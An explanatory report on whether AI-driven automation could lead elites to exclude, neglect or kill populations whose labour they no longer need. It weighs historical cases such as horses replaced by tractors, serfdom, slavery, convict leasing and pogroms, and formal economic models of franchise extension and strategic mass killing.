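# Would AI-enabled states exclude or kill people whose labour they no longer need? What history shows about elites and the populations beneath them

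## The question and its terms

For most of recorded history, rulers have needed large numbers of ordinary people to grow food, run mills, fight in armies and pay taxes. Artificial intelligence (AI), combined with robots, could weaken or end that dependence, and economists and AI researchers have begun to ask what states and owners would then do with people whose work they no longer need. Elites have been in similar positions before. Landlords have replaced tenants with sheep, settlers have wanted land but not the people living on it, and governments with enough oil have managed without taxpayers. These cases are some of the best evidence of what elites might do again.

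"Surplus population" is an old term for people whose labour their rulers do not need. It describes the rulers' view, not the people's worth. The elite is the group that controls the state, the main sources of income, or both.

### The argument in three steps

The fear that AI will put most people in danger has a simple structure:

1. Elites treat people well or badly according to how much they need them.
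2. AI will remove the need.
3. So elites will discard people.

Versions differ mainly in how bad the outcome is. In the writer Peter Frase's "exterminism", the rich kill off the poor, while in the "intelligence curse", an analogy with oil states, governments merely lose interest in their citizens.

The first step has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, being needed is one of several things that protect people, alongside law, custom, affection and the fear of revenge, so losing it makes them less safe by some unknown amount. On the strong reading, being needed is the only protection, so an elite that needs nobody has no reason to keep anybody alive. Even the strong reading does not predict a massacre, because having no reason to keep people alive is not a reason to kill them. Killing takes organisation and carries some risk, so it needs a motive of its own: desire for the land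 people live on, the expense of feeding them, fear of a revolt, or a belief that they are enemies.

The second step combines several claims. People have leverage because they can withhold work, taxes or military service, or threaten revolt. Software that replaces clerks takes away their power to strike and reduces the income tax they pay. But it does little to reduce a government's need for soldiers and police, and ending that need may require quite different machines.

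The third step is the vaguest, because "discard" could mean anything from a small pension to a mass grave.

### What "discard" could mean

Five outcomes cover most of the range:

- Support: those in power give income, food or services to people whose work they do not need.
- Exclusion: they remove people from land, jobs, rights or territory but leave them alive.
- Repression: they use surveillance, imprisonment and limited violence to stop resistance.
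- Neglect: they let people die whom they could have saved.
- Mass killing: they deliberately kill large numbers of defenceless people, including by planned starvation.

The list includes support because that is what happens if the third step is wrong. A government can also combine outcomes, for example by paying its citizens a stipend, jailing the ones who organise and deporting foreigners in the same year.

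Cases can be hard to classify under these definitions. Suppose an army drives villagers across a frontier into a desert. If there is water and a town within reach, this is exclusion, even though some of the old and sick will probably die on the road. If the officers know there is no water and shoot whoever turns back, it is mass killing, with the desert as the weapon. In an intermediate case, officials sign the order without asking what lies beyond the frontier. The first deaths are then neglect as well as exclusion, because nobody planned them and a little care would have prevented them. If the officials receive reports of the deaths and let the marches continue, they are knowingly sending people to die, and the case becomes mass killing.

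If a finance ministry cuts a relief programme during a famine when the state could have kept paying for it, this is neglect, even if the minister knows that people will die. It becomes mass killing if the deaths are the purpose, or if officials also seize food or close the roads, because the state's actions then kill people who might have saved themselves. If the treasury is empty and nobody will lend, cutting the programme is neither neglect nor mass killing.

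This report separates neglect from mass killing because they have different causes, although a minister who knowingly lets a million people starve may well be morally no better than one who has them shot. Neglect requires little more than indifference and control of a budget, while mass killing requires orders, people willing to carry them out, and a motive. Evidence that rulers drift easily into neglect is therefore not yet evidence that they will commit mass killing.

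The boundary between repression and mass killing is also blurred. Troops who fire into a crowd to clear a square are repressing it. If they then search the surrounding district and kill families who took no part, they are committing mass killing. In all these cases the classification depends partly on intent, which rulers seldom write down. Historians have to infer it from what officials knew, whether they blocked escape or outside aid, and whether they carried on after the first reports of deaths.

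### The comparison with horses

The best-known illustration of the second step comes from Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics. In a 1983 chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering (reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015), Leontief argued that computers would take over mental work as engines had taken over physical work, and that the role of humans as the most important factor of production would shrink. He compared this to the fate of farm horses, whose role shrank and then vanished with the tractor, and wrote of "20 million unemployed horses".

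*Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, an article by the technology economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), gives the fuller series behind that round number. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways and the telegraph spread. By 1960 three million horses were left, a fall of about 86 per cent.

Economists usually answer this kind of worry with comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, people can still do the work where their disadvantage is smallest, which frees the machines for the rest. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a forum essay by an economist, uses a worked example to show why this did not save the horse. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the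 horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who has one of each and three acres to plough can give one acre to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer does better without it.

Upkeep is the cost of keeping an animal or a person alive at a stated standard. No economic law guarantees that work will always earn that much, and somewhat cheaper upkeep does not help enough. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the number of working horses still fell.

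The comparison with horses shows that labour can lose its value, but it is much less useful for forecasting what happens to the labourers. Unlike horses, people can own capital, vote and revolt, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out. They wrote that Leontief had missed important differences of this kind, which is a little unfair, since his chapter already mentions voting. He remarked that if horses had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, things would have gone very differently for them, and Congress could have put them all out to pasture. He proposed shorter working hours and income transfers for people.

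It is unclear how much these differences protect people. Ownership protects only those who own something. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point to Alaska, where voters approved a fund that pays residents a yearly share of the state's oil income, $1,884 each in 2014. But they also quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned next to nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of the wealth. Votes matter only where governments count them and obey the result. Peter Turchin, who studies how societies break down, puts the horse's social power at zero and notes that horses did not rebel when they were sent to the glue factory. People do rebel, but on his reading of history they fail without organisers from a breakaway part of the elite. Rulers must also fear a revolt for it to work, and they may fear it less if their police are automated.

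A fourth difference between people and horses, which economists tend to leave out, is that elites have social ties to the people below them. Members of an elite have cousins, old schoolfriends and home towns, and they share a language and often a religion with the wider population. These ties weaken with distance, so they protect a ruler's own ethnic group or region a good deal, but perhaps do very little for a despised minority or foreigners. This is one reason to expect the same state to treat different surplus populations differently.

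The horses' fate was also milder than the glue factory suggests, and the agricultural record does not support Turchin's description of it as, in effect, a genocide. The herd seems to have dwindled mainly because farmers stopped breeding replacements. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the American tractor, puts the farm herd's peak at 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918. In the early 1920s, the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising a colt, and breeding fell sharply too. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms, but federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6 per cent of that number. The share rose after the war but never reached half. These figures omit uninspected plants, so the true numbers were higher. Many farmers, however, kept their old animals after buying a tractor, partly out of attachment.

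The human equivalent would be a population that shrinks because fewer children are born. People mostly decide for themselves whether to have children, so a state that wanted to control births as horse breeders do would have to use force. Compulsory sterilisation counts as exclusion under the definitions above, because it takes away a right but leaves the person alive. The Genocide Convention of 1948, however, counts measures to prevent births within a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as genocide if the intent is to destroy the group.

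### Superfluous people before AI

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that capitalism constantly produces a "relative surplus population", which he also called an industrial reserve army. He meant more workers than employers currently want, whereas Thomas Malthus had meant more people than the land can feed. Marx's surplus workers were still useful to employers, who hired them in a boom and at other times relied on their competition for jobs to hold down everyone else's wages. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote about stateless refugees and uprooted masses whom no country wanted and who lacked even this use. She warned that death camps would still tempt governments after the regimes that built them had fallen, as a quick answer to the problem of people who are economically superfluous and socially rootless. She did not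 think that the Nazis had killed Jews for being useless, and she stressed how little economic sense the camps made. Under full automation, employers would not need extra workers even in a boom, so the unemployed would no longer be a reserve army and would be in the position of the people Arendt described.

### AI and jobs in late 2026

Full automation means that machines do nearly all paid and military work more cheaply than people could. It is a premise for examining what would follow, and no economy is close to it at the end of 2026.

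The clearest effects so far are on young people looking for a first job. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records and finds no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed people. The three economists present it as a descriptive finding, not as proof that AI caused it, and it shrinks once they account for education.

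France looks similar. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. The press put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Yet firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. There is even less sign of an effect in Canada. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026), Mehdi and Frenette found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in both exposed and unexposed occupations. They could not separate any effect of AI from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have more trouble getting into highly exposed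 jobs, while people who already hold such jobs lose or leave them about as often as anyone else. The French Treasury concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

These effects are small and provide little evidence about the long run in either direction. In 1900, horse numbers showed no sign of the coming decline. As late as 1940, by Olmstead and Rhode's count, 53 per cent of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, although tractors already supplied about 65 per cent of farm draft power.

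Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance and how much human work it will replace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought that the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. These are forecasts of machine intelligence, not full automation, which also requires cheap robots that can lay pipes, nurse the sick and patrol borders. Among experts who expect AI mainly to replace human work, some foresee partial automation and others nearly complete automation, in which people take part in the economy only as owners and consumers.

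Some economists doubt that the end point can be reached. In *The Race Between Man and Machine*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo answer Leontief that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, so employment can hold up as long as technology keeps creating such tasks. Anyone who assumes full automation must assume that this stops or that machines take the new tasks as well. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Albrecht explains that demand for labour would collapse completely only if no spending paid for human work anywhere in the supply chain, including cleaning the factory. That fairly describes zero demand, but the three-step argument doesn't require demand to fall that far. An elite could stop depending on nine-tenths of a population while still employing the rest as cooks, priests and bodyguards.

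## How being needed protects people, and where the protection stops

A ruler who depends on people has two separate reasons not to harm them. One is their value, because when a worker dies, the ruler or employer loses what that worker would have produced. The other is their leverage, the power to withhold something or to revolt. People often have both, as a skilled miner who can strike does, but they can have one without much of the other. An enslaved cane-cutter was worth a good deal of money to a planter but had very little power to refuse him. A government may get nothing of value from a crowd of unemployed men in its capital and still fear a revolt.

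An owner has reason to look after an asset only up to what the asset is worth. People with leverage can demand more than that, and have often got it.

### Scarce workers and serfdom

The economist Domar (1969) argued in *The Causes of Slavery* that where workers are scarce, and therefore needed, they could just as easily lose their freedom as be treated well. Where land is so plentiful that any peasant can start a farm, a landowner must pay a hired hand as much as the hand could earn by farming for himself, which leaves the landowner nothing to live on. Landowners can then live without working only if the state stops peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners can exist together, but never all three.

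His main case was Russia. From the later fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars and paid its soldiers in land, because it could not raise enough in taxes. But land without peasants yielded no income, and many peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory in the south and east. Landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move. In 1550 the peasants were free, and a hundred years later they were serfs.

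Domar's theory also covers the opposite case, which is closer to the position of a surplus population. If the population grows until wages fall to bare subsistence, people "become free provided they stay poor," as Domar put it, because a free labourer then costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble.

The Black Death is a difficult case for this theory. The plague killed perhaps 40 per cent of Europeans between 1347 and 1352 and left the survivors with far more land each. Yet serfdom kept declining in western Europe, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later imposed it more harshly, in what historians call the second serfdom. Domar admitted that he had no good economic explanation for England. He suggested instead that landlords could not unite behind a ban on movement because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to lure away other landlords' peasants.

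*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model that allows for both outcomes. An employer who has found a worker offers him a wage that depends on results, and decides how much to spend on "guns", meaning guards, confiscated papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes leaving painful. A worker who refuses the offer gets u − g, where u is his outside option, or what he could earn elsewhere, and g is the harm the employer can do him as he leaves. The employer therefore needs to make an offer worth only u − g, so each extra unit of coercion makes the worker one unit worse off.

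Coercion is most profitable when an employer wants hard work. To get it, he has to reward success, and the harder people work, the more often they succeed and the more often he has to pay. Threats let him cut those payments. A coerced worker is therefore worse off with a more productive employer, who has more to gain from threatening him, so being more valuable can lead to worse treatment for people who cannot leave.

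When labour becomes scarce, the goods it produces become more expensive, which makes coercion more profitable. But workers can also earn more elsewhere, which makes them harder to coerce. Coercion increases if scarcity raises the price of the goods by more than it raises what workers could earn elsewhere, and otherwise falls. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that after the plague, western European peasants could leave, especially for the towns, while eastern towns were few and weak and western buyers were bidding up the price of eastern grain. They offer this as a plausible reading and did not measure either effect.

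Later work partly supports both halves of the model. Klein and Ogilvie (2018) tested Domar's idea on villages in Bohemia and concluded that economic fundamentals, alongside politics, helped shape serfdom there. Slaves in the British West Indies gained their freedom in 1838, and many could have lived by farming small plots. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, uses data from 14 sugar islands up to 1913 to study how planters responded. Planters lobbied for laws to evict and jail squatters, and these laws made it harder to live without plantation wages.

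The same model implies that if machines made a person's labour nearly worthless, employers would stop coercing him, because they would gain nothing from it. He would then get u, his outside option. A peasant with land can live on that. But if machines also do the other jobs and someone else owns the land, u may be too little to live on.

### When a replacement costs less than upkeep

An owner's interest in a worker's survival depends on the cost of replacing him. Suppose a planter can run his estate in two ways. Each year under a milder regime, a slave produces £16 worth of sugar and costs £6 in food and care, and 2 in every 100 slaves die. Under a harsher regime, each produces £20 and costs £4, but 10 in every 100 die. The harsher regime earns £16 per slave after upkeep instead of £10, but it also kills 8 more people in every 100, whom the planter has to replace.

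If a new slave costs £50, the extra replacements cost the owner £4 a year for each slave on the estate, and working people to death pays. It no longer pays at £100, when the replacements cost £8. The break-even price is £75, the yearly gain divided by the extra death rate. These figures are invented and leave out interest and the cost of raising children. Where buying an adult costs less than raising a child, an owner also has little financial reason to spare pregnant women or feed infants properly.

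The price of replacing a slave depends on the supply. Domar noted that in a well-organised market a slave's price comes close to the present value of everything he will produce beyond his upkeep. Without imports, births limit the supply and sellers make large profits. A steady flow of captives from abroad keeps prices down.

Caribbean sugar planters could keep buying newly enslaved Africans for most of the eighteenth century. Slave ships landed about 2.3 million Africans in the British Caribbean, according to the SlaveVoyages database, which historians compiled from shipping records. Only about 670,000 enslaved people were living there at emancipation in 1834. Part of the difference is people whom traders shipped on to Spanish colonies. Mainland North America received fewer than 400,000 Africans but had almost four million enslaved people by 1860.

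Death rates among new arrivals were terrible. On the Codrington estates in Barbados, owned by a Church of England missionary society, four in ten of the slaves bought in 1740 were dead within three years, according to Adam Hochschild's history *Bury the Chains* (2005). That is roughly 16 per cent a year. As slave prices rose, and especially after Parliament banned the trade in 1807, many planters tried harder to keep mothers and infants alive, as we would expect from the example. But the deaths had other causes besides cheap replacements. Cutting and boiling cane was heavier work than growing tobacco, and tropical diseases killed many newcomers. The ships also brought more men than women, so there were fewer births to offset the deaths.

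Convict leasing in the American South is a more extreme case, because a replacement cost the employer almost nothing. After the Civil War, southern states rented out their prisoners, most of them Black men and many convicted of petty offences, to mines, railway builders and planters. The employer paid the state a fee and lost no capital when a prisoner died. One employer said in 1883 that before the war a man could afford to take care of a good slave because he owned him, but with convicts it was "one dies, get another". Douglas Blackmon reports in *Slavery by Another Name* (2008) that nearly 20 per cent of Alabama's leased prisoners died in the first two years of the system, 35 per cent in the third and about 45 per cent in the fourth. David Oshinsky's *Worse Than Slavery* (1996) records that 126 of 735 Black convicts in Mississippi died in 1882, or 17 per cent, against 2 of 83 white convicts.

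These employers badly needed labour but could replace any individual worker. So a population can lose the protection of being needed long before full automation. If AI put half the workforce out of a job, the other half would still be productive, but employers could replace any of them with someone unemployed. Free workers can at least quit a job that is killing them, although quitting is more dangerous when many others are looking for work.

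### Revolt and the vote

Slaves and convicts had little leverage, but the slaves of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and went on to found Haiti. Elsewhere the threat of revolt seems to have won ordinary people a share of political power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them, when the elites could have paid angry crowds to go home.

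They answer that the crowd has no reason to trust the offer, because the elite can stop paying once the unrest has passed. Giving people the vote makes the offer credible because it changes who will decide on taxes later.

A simplified version of their model makes the condition explicit. Let y be a poor person's yearly income without any redistribution, and T the amount that redistribution would add. Let r be the yearly income the poor expect after a revolution, allowing for the destruction. In any later year there is a chance q that a revolt will again be possible, and people count next year's income at a fraction β of this year's. If the elite keeps power and pays only when it is frightened, its offer is worth the same as a steady income of y + T[1 − β(1 − q)]. Under democracy the poor get y + T every year. The vote is therefore what prevents a revolution when

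y + T[1 − β(1 − q)] < r ≤ y + T.

If y = £10, T = £4, r = £12 and β = 0.9, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a credible threat in any later year, the elite's offer is worth only £10.76 a year. That is less than the £12 the poor would get by revolting, so the elite has to give them the vote. If the chance is seven in ten, the offer is worth £12.92 and handouts are enough. The poor therefore win more from a threat that seldom returns than from a constant one, because they know they will not get another chance to revolt soon. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its powerful socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

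Poor people's output as workers affects this condition only through the income they expect with and without a revolution. Unemployed people could therefore have leverage too. But if a revolution is so unlikely to succeed that r falls below y, the elite don't have to concede anything, however low y is. The basic model also leaves out repression, which an elite may prefer if they would lose less by it than by sharing power.

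The vote is not a permanent guarantee either. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999), the elite can overthrow democracy in a coup. It has more reason to do so in a very unequal country, where the poor have more to gain from redistribution and the rich have more to lose. Such countries may swing back and forth between democracy and elite rule.

The timing of many reforms fits the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands made democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. In England, the Swing riots of 1830 came shortly before the Reform Act of 1832. But news of a revolution abroad also spreads its ideas, so timing alone can't show whether reform came from fear or imitation. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri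 and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite itself wanted a wider franchise, because politicians with more voters to please would spend on public goods such as sewers and clean water instead of favours for a few. If they are right, the elite's own interests explain some of what the theory attributes to fear.

### Mass armies and taxes

Governments have also made concessions when they needed millions of soldiers. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared top tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. They counted a country as mobilised for mass war if it was at war with another state and had at least 2 per cent of its own population in the armed forces. Taxes on the rich rose steeply in these countries, most of all during and after the First World War, and much less in countries that stayed out of the fighting.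 The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Giving more people the vote had no consistent effect of its own on top tax rates.

This is weaker evidence for leverage than it appears. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the higher taxes to an argument about fairness, not to bargaining by soldiers. Many voters and politicians at the time were persuaded that if the state conscripts young men, it should also conscript the wealth of those who stay at home and profit from the war. That argument requires both a mass army and a public that politicians have to persuade.

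Conscription is also only loosely linked to voting rights. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to all men over 21, to many women over 30 and even to servicemen aged 19. But Russia had conscripted millions of peasants by 1917 without giving them much political say, and the United States drafted Black southerners whose home states kept them from voting for decades afterwards. Conscription seems to have helped mainly people who could already organise. It also gives soldiers a chance to refuse orders, and such refusals finally brought down the tsar.

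The need for mass armies has been fading for some time. Scheve and Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, traced the size of the armed forces of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies possible by moving and feeding them, and that accurate long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. In many rich countries top tax rates have fallen a long way since the 1970s, but citizens have kept their votes and most of their welfare states. So losing one kind of leverage, their value as soldiers, has not made their position collapse in half a century. But these citizens still work and pay taxes, so their experience does not show what would happen if they lost every kind of leverage at once.

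Taxpayers have leverage for much the same reason as peasants who can run away to a town. The political scientists Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Lien argued in 1985 that rulers consult more with people who can hide or move their wealth. A ruler therefore has more reason to consult a merchant who can ship his capital to another port than a farmer whose wealth is in his field. By this logic, a government's need for revenue gives taxpayers leverage only if they have some way to withhold it.

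### Whether usefulness protects minorities

Minorities are a harder test of whether being needed protects people, because they often have an economic role but few votes and no army. In *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019) studied the pogroms of the Black Death, when people across Europe accused Jews of spreading the plague by poisoning wells. Of the 124 towns that had a Jewish community and for which they could estimate plague deaths, 58 attacked or expelled their Jews between 1347 and 1352.

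Persecution was less likely in towns where the plague killed more people, although more deaths might have been expected to provoke more rage. Each additional percentage point of mortality went with a fall of 0.9 percentage points in the probability of persecution, which puts the probability at about 70 per cent in a town that lost 15 per cent of its people and 29 per cent in one that lost 60 per cent. The relationship may well be causal, since the plague's severity depended a good deal on chance. The disease reached Europe through Messina in Sicily and was most virulent early on, so Jedwab and colleagues used a town's connections to Messina and its date of infection to isolate that element of chance. They still found a protective effect, and in some versions of the analysis it was larger.

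Their preferred explanation is that towns needed Jewish lenders and traders more after the plague had killed many of their inhabitants. Each percentage point of mortality did reduce the risk of persecution more in towns where Jews lent money (by 1.4 points) than elsewhere (by 0.6 points). But in the same regression, lending towns start with a risk 60 points higher. At 40 per cent mortality, close to the average, they would still have been about 28 points more likely to persecute Jews than other towns. The two groups become equally dangerous only when the plague has killed between 65 and 75 per cent of the inhabitants, depending on how one defines a lending town. The study is therefore decent evidence that high mortality made Jews safer, but much weaker evidence that lending money protected them.

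One reason is that a lender is useful to some people and a creditor or rival to others. Strasbourg's council tried to protect the city's Jews, whom it valued as merchants and lenders. Artisans and nobles resented them, and guild members saw them as competitors. After the council's opponents overthrew it, one of the new government's first acts was to destroy the Jewish community. Higher plague mortality also protected Jews less in towns that the plague reached in October, when many farmers had loans to repay, though Jedwab and colleagues are cautious about the reason.

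Competition among rulers could be as dangerous. Finley and Koyama (2018) found that persecutions of Jews in the Holy Roman Empire were more intense in places under archbishops, bishops or free cities than in those under the emperor. They suggest that rival authorities competed for the income from Jewish moneylending, which left the lenders exposed in a crisis. A ruler who may lose a source of income to rivals has less reason to protect the people who produce it.

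Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, argues that usefulness protects a minority better when the minority supplies something the majority wants but can neither seize nor copy, and when the majority shares in the gains. Muslim traders in medieval India met these conditions. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, the pilgrimage to Mecca gave them access to a huge market and a network of sea routes that Hindus could not reproduce. Almost any Muslim could join the trade, so competition kept prices down and spread the benefits. In inland cities such as Ahmadabad, by contrast, Muslim and Hindu craftsmen competed for the same patrons.

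Jha compared 59 towns that had been medieval ports with 476 others. About 10 per cent of the ports had a Hindu–Muslim riot between 1850 and 1950, against 42 per cent of the other towns. After adjusting for geography and political history, he found that the ports had about a fifth as many riots. The ports were more religiously mixed and somewhat poorer than the other towns, and researchers usually associate both traits with more violence.

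Traders might have chosen places that were already peaceful, so Jha also looked at natural harbours, which attracted ships for reasons unrelated to how peaceful the inhabitants were. Towns that became ports because they had a harbour showed a similar reduction in riots. The raw difference is less impressive, with riots in 6 of the 59 ports and 9 of the 53 harbour towns that never became ports. Officials were also less likely to record riots in obscure towns, and many old ports had become obscure, so Jha used only the 248 towns with complete records for his main estimates.

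The most interesting result for a surplus population is how long the peace lasted. European competition had ended Muslim dominance of the sea trade by the early eighteenth century, but the old ports were still calmer two hundred years later, and between 1950 and 1995 they had about half as many riots as comparable towns. Jha argues that centuries of trade had left behind guilds, charities, joint businesses and habits of trust, which kept the peace after the original need had gone. These did not always prevent violence. Surat, one of the old ports he describes, had a reputation for peace, yet rioters killed well over a hundred people there in December 1992, mainly in the newer industrial districts. All this evidence concerns violence between neighbours. A town's guilds and charities may be much less able to restrain a government, which has its own police and soldiers and does not need their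 cooperation.

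## A model of when ruling groups kill

Useful work and the power to revolt both protect people, but those who have only the power to revolt may be in more danger than those who have neither. Rulers have to buy off anyone who might overthrow them. If those people's work is worth less than it costs to buy them off, the rulers gain by getting rid of them. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) turns this reasoning into a formal model and tests parts of it on data.

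Rohner (2017) explains in *The Economics of Conflict and Peace* that a government that kills or expels part of a minority can keep a larger share of the country's wealth, but the economy shrinks because fewer people are producing. Where most income comes from labour, the loss usually outweighs the gain. Extracting oil takes little local labour, so a government that relies on oil revenue loses much less.

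### The condition for peace

In the model, two groups share a country of N people. Each person's work yields β a year, so labour produces βN in total. The country also has rents R, which need no labour. The ruling group, with Nj members, decides how to divide the total income. The weaker group, with Ni members, can accept its share or revolt. A war costs d, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the population. Both groups value next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, so a δ close to 1 means they are patient.

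Suppose first that the rulers have unlimited power, meaning that no law or foreign government restricts how they divide the country's income. Only the threat of revolt does. Peace then holds when

R < (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβNj.

One way to reach this condition is to compare what the rulers would save by killing the weaker group with what they would lose.

They would save whatever they now have to pay to prevent a revolt, and that depends on what a revolt is worth to the rebels. Rebels who win take the year's output and rents, less the cost of the war, which comes to βN + R − d. They then kill the old rulers' group, and in every later year they have the rents and their own output, R + βNi. A yearly sum that starts next year is worth δ/(1 − δ) times its amount today. Victory is therefore worth

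W = βN + R − d + (R + βNi) × δ/(1 − δ).

The rebels' chance of winning is Ni/N, so the rulers have to leave them at least W × Ni/N.

Rulers who killed the weaker group would lose its output from next year onwards, which is worth βNi × δ/(1 − δ). Peace holds if this loss is larger than the saving, and rearranging gives the condition above.

The first term in the condition, (d − βN)(1 − δ), is the cost of a war minus the year's labour output that the winner would seize. The factor 1 − δ converts this one-off amount into an equivalent yearly one. A more destructive war makes revolt less attractive, so the rulers can give up less to keep the peace. The second term, δβNj, is the ruling group's output, which also discourages revolt because successful rebels would lose it if they killed that group.

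If rents are above the threshold, the rulers would rather kill the weaker group than pay it. A group that expects to be killed has nothing to lose by fighting first, so the two sides go to war and the winner kills the loser. *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2016) notes that real mass killings are typically planned by groups in power and come at the end of civil wars.

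### When labour is worth nothing

Full automation would push β towards zero. The following figures are a calculation from the published condition, not results that Esteban and colleagues report.

Suppose a country has 100 people, half of them in the ruling group, with d = 50 and δ = 0.9. If each person produces 1 a year, peace holds as long as rents are below 40. If nobody produces anything, peace holds only if rents are below 5. The threshold also falls sharply when war does less damage. Rohner cites an estimate that the average civil war reduces a country's GDP by about 15 per cent, and with d = 15 the threshold falls from 36.5 to 1.5 when people stop producing.

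With d back at 50, suppose that rents are 20. When people are productive, the rulers have to leave the weaker group income with a total discounted value of 350, or 35 a year, to prevent a revolt. Killing the group would cost them output worth 450, so they are better off paying. When labour is worthless, a revolt would capture less, so the rulers can prevent one for only 75, or 7.5 a year. But they would now lose nothing by killing the group, so it is in far more danger even though it is much cheaper to keep quiet.

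This result reverses if people are impatient. At δ = 0.6, the threshold rises from 10 to 20 when labour loses its value, so peace becomes easier to keep. Impatient people care mostly about this year's gains, and the winner in a productive country can seize a lot of output right away. In a country where labour produces nothing, the winner gets only the rents, which may not cover the cost of the war. With two groups of equal size, the loss of productivity makes killing more likely only if δ is above two-thirds.

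A δ of two-thirds implies great impatience if a "year" in the model is one calendar year, but less if it stands for a longer period. Rohner puts the average civil war at about seven years. If one period lasts that long, δ exceeds two-thirds only for people who value next year's income at more than about 94 per cent of this year's. A secure dynasty may well value the future that highly, but juntas that expect a coup and rebels who expect to die soon probably do not.

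The required patience also depends on the size of the ruling group. In general, δ has to be above N/(N + Nj), which is 0.53 if the rulers' group makes up 90 per cent of the population and 0.91 if it makes up 10 per cent. With a 10 per cent group and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 4 when people are productive and 5 when they are not. The loss of productivity hardly matters there because a ruling group that small is always in danger. If chances of victory equal population shares, the other 90 per cent of the population has a 90 per cent chance of winning a revolt.

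That assumption is acceptable for two ethnic groups that both have villages, young men and rifles. It is much less plausible for a few thousand owners of automated companies in conflict with everyone else, because the outcome would depend mainly on who controlled the weapons.

### When people cannot revolt

If the weaker group's chance of winning falls to zero, for example because the rulers have an army it cannot beat, the rulers no longer have to pay anything to prevent a revolt. They can keep all the rents without killing anybody, so killing gains them nothing.

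The table uses the same country as before, with rents of 20 and δ = 0.9. All amounts are totals for present and future years, discounted to today.

| The weaker group | Cost of leaving it alive | Output lost by killing it | Rulers' gain from killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive, 50% chance of winning | 350 | 450 | −100 |
| Productive, no chance of winning | 0 | 450 | −450 |
| Unproductive, 50% chance of winning | 75 | 0 | 75 |
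| Unproductive, 1% chance of winning | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unproductive, no chance of winning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, people are most at risk of being killed when they are useless to their rulers but still a threat to them. Productive people who cannot revolt are the least at risk, although their rulers take everything they make. The slaves in the previous section whose owners could not cheaply replace them were in roughly this position.

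When labour is worthless, rulers in the model gain from killing even if the chance of a successful revolt is 1 per cent. But the gain is then only 1.5, while the rents are worth 200. Almost any drawback missing from the model, such as trade sanctions, a mutiny or a bad conscience, would outweigh it. If the chance is 50 per cent, the gain is 75, more than a third of the value of the rents, and small drawbacks would not deter the rulers.

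The model suggests that AI's effect would depend on the order in which machines replace workers and security forces. Income from machines that need no workers resembles rents, so full automation would reduce β and raise R. Both changes make peace harder to keep between patient groups of similar size. Automated police and soldiers would make peace easier to keep by reducing the chance of a successful revolt. The worst period in the model would come if machines replaced most workers well before they made revolt hopeless, because the rulers would no longer need most people's labour but would still fear a revolt.

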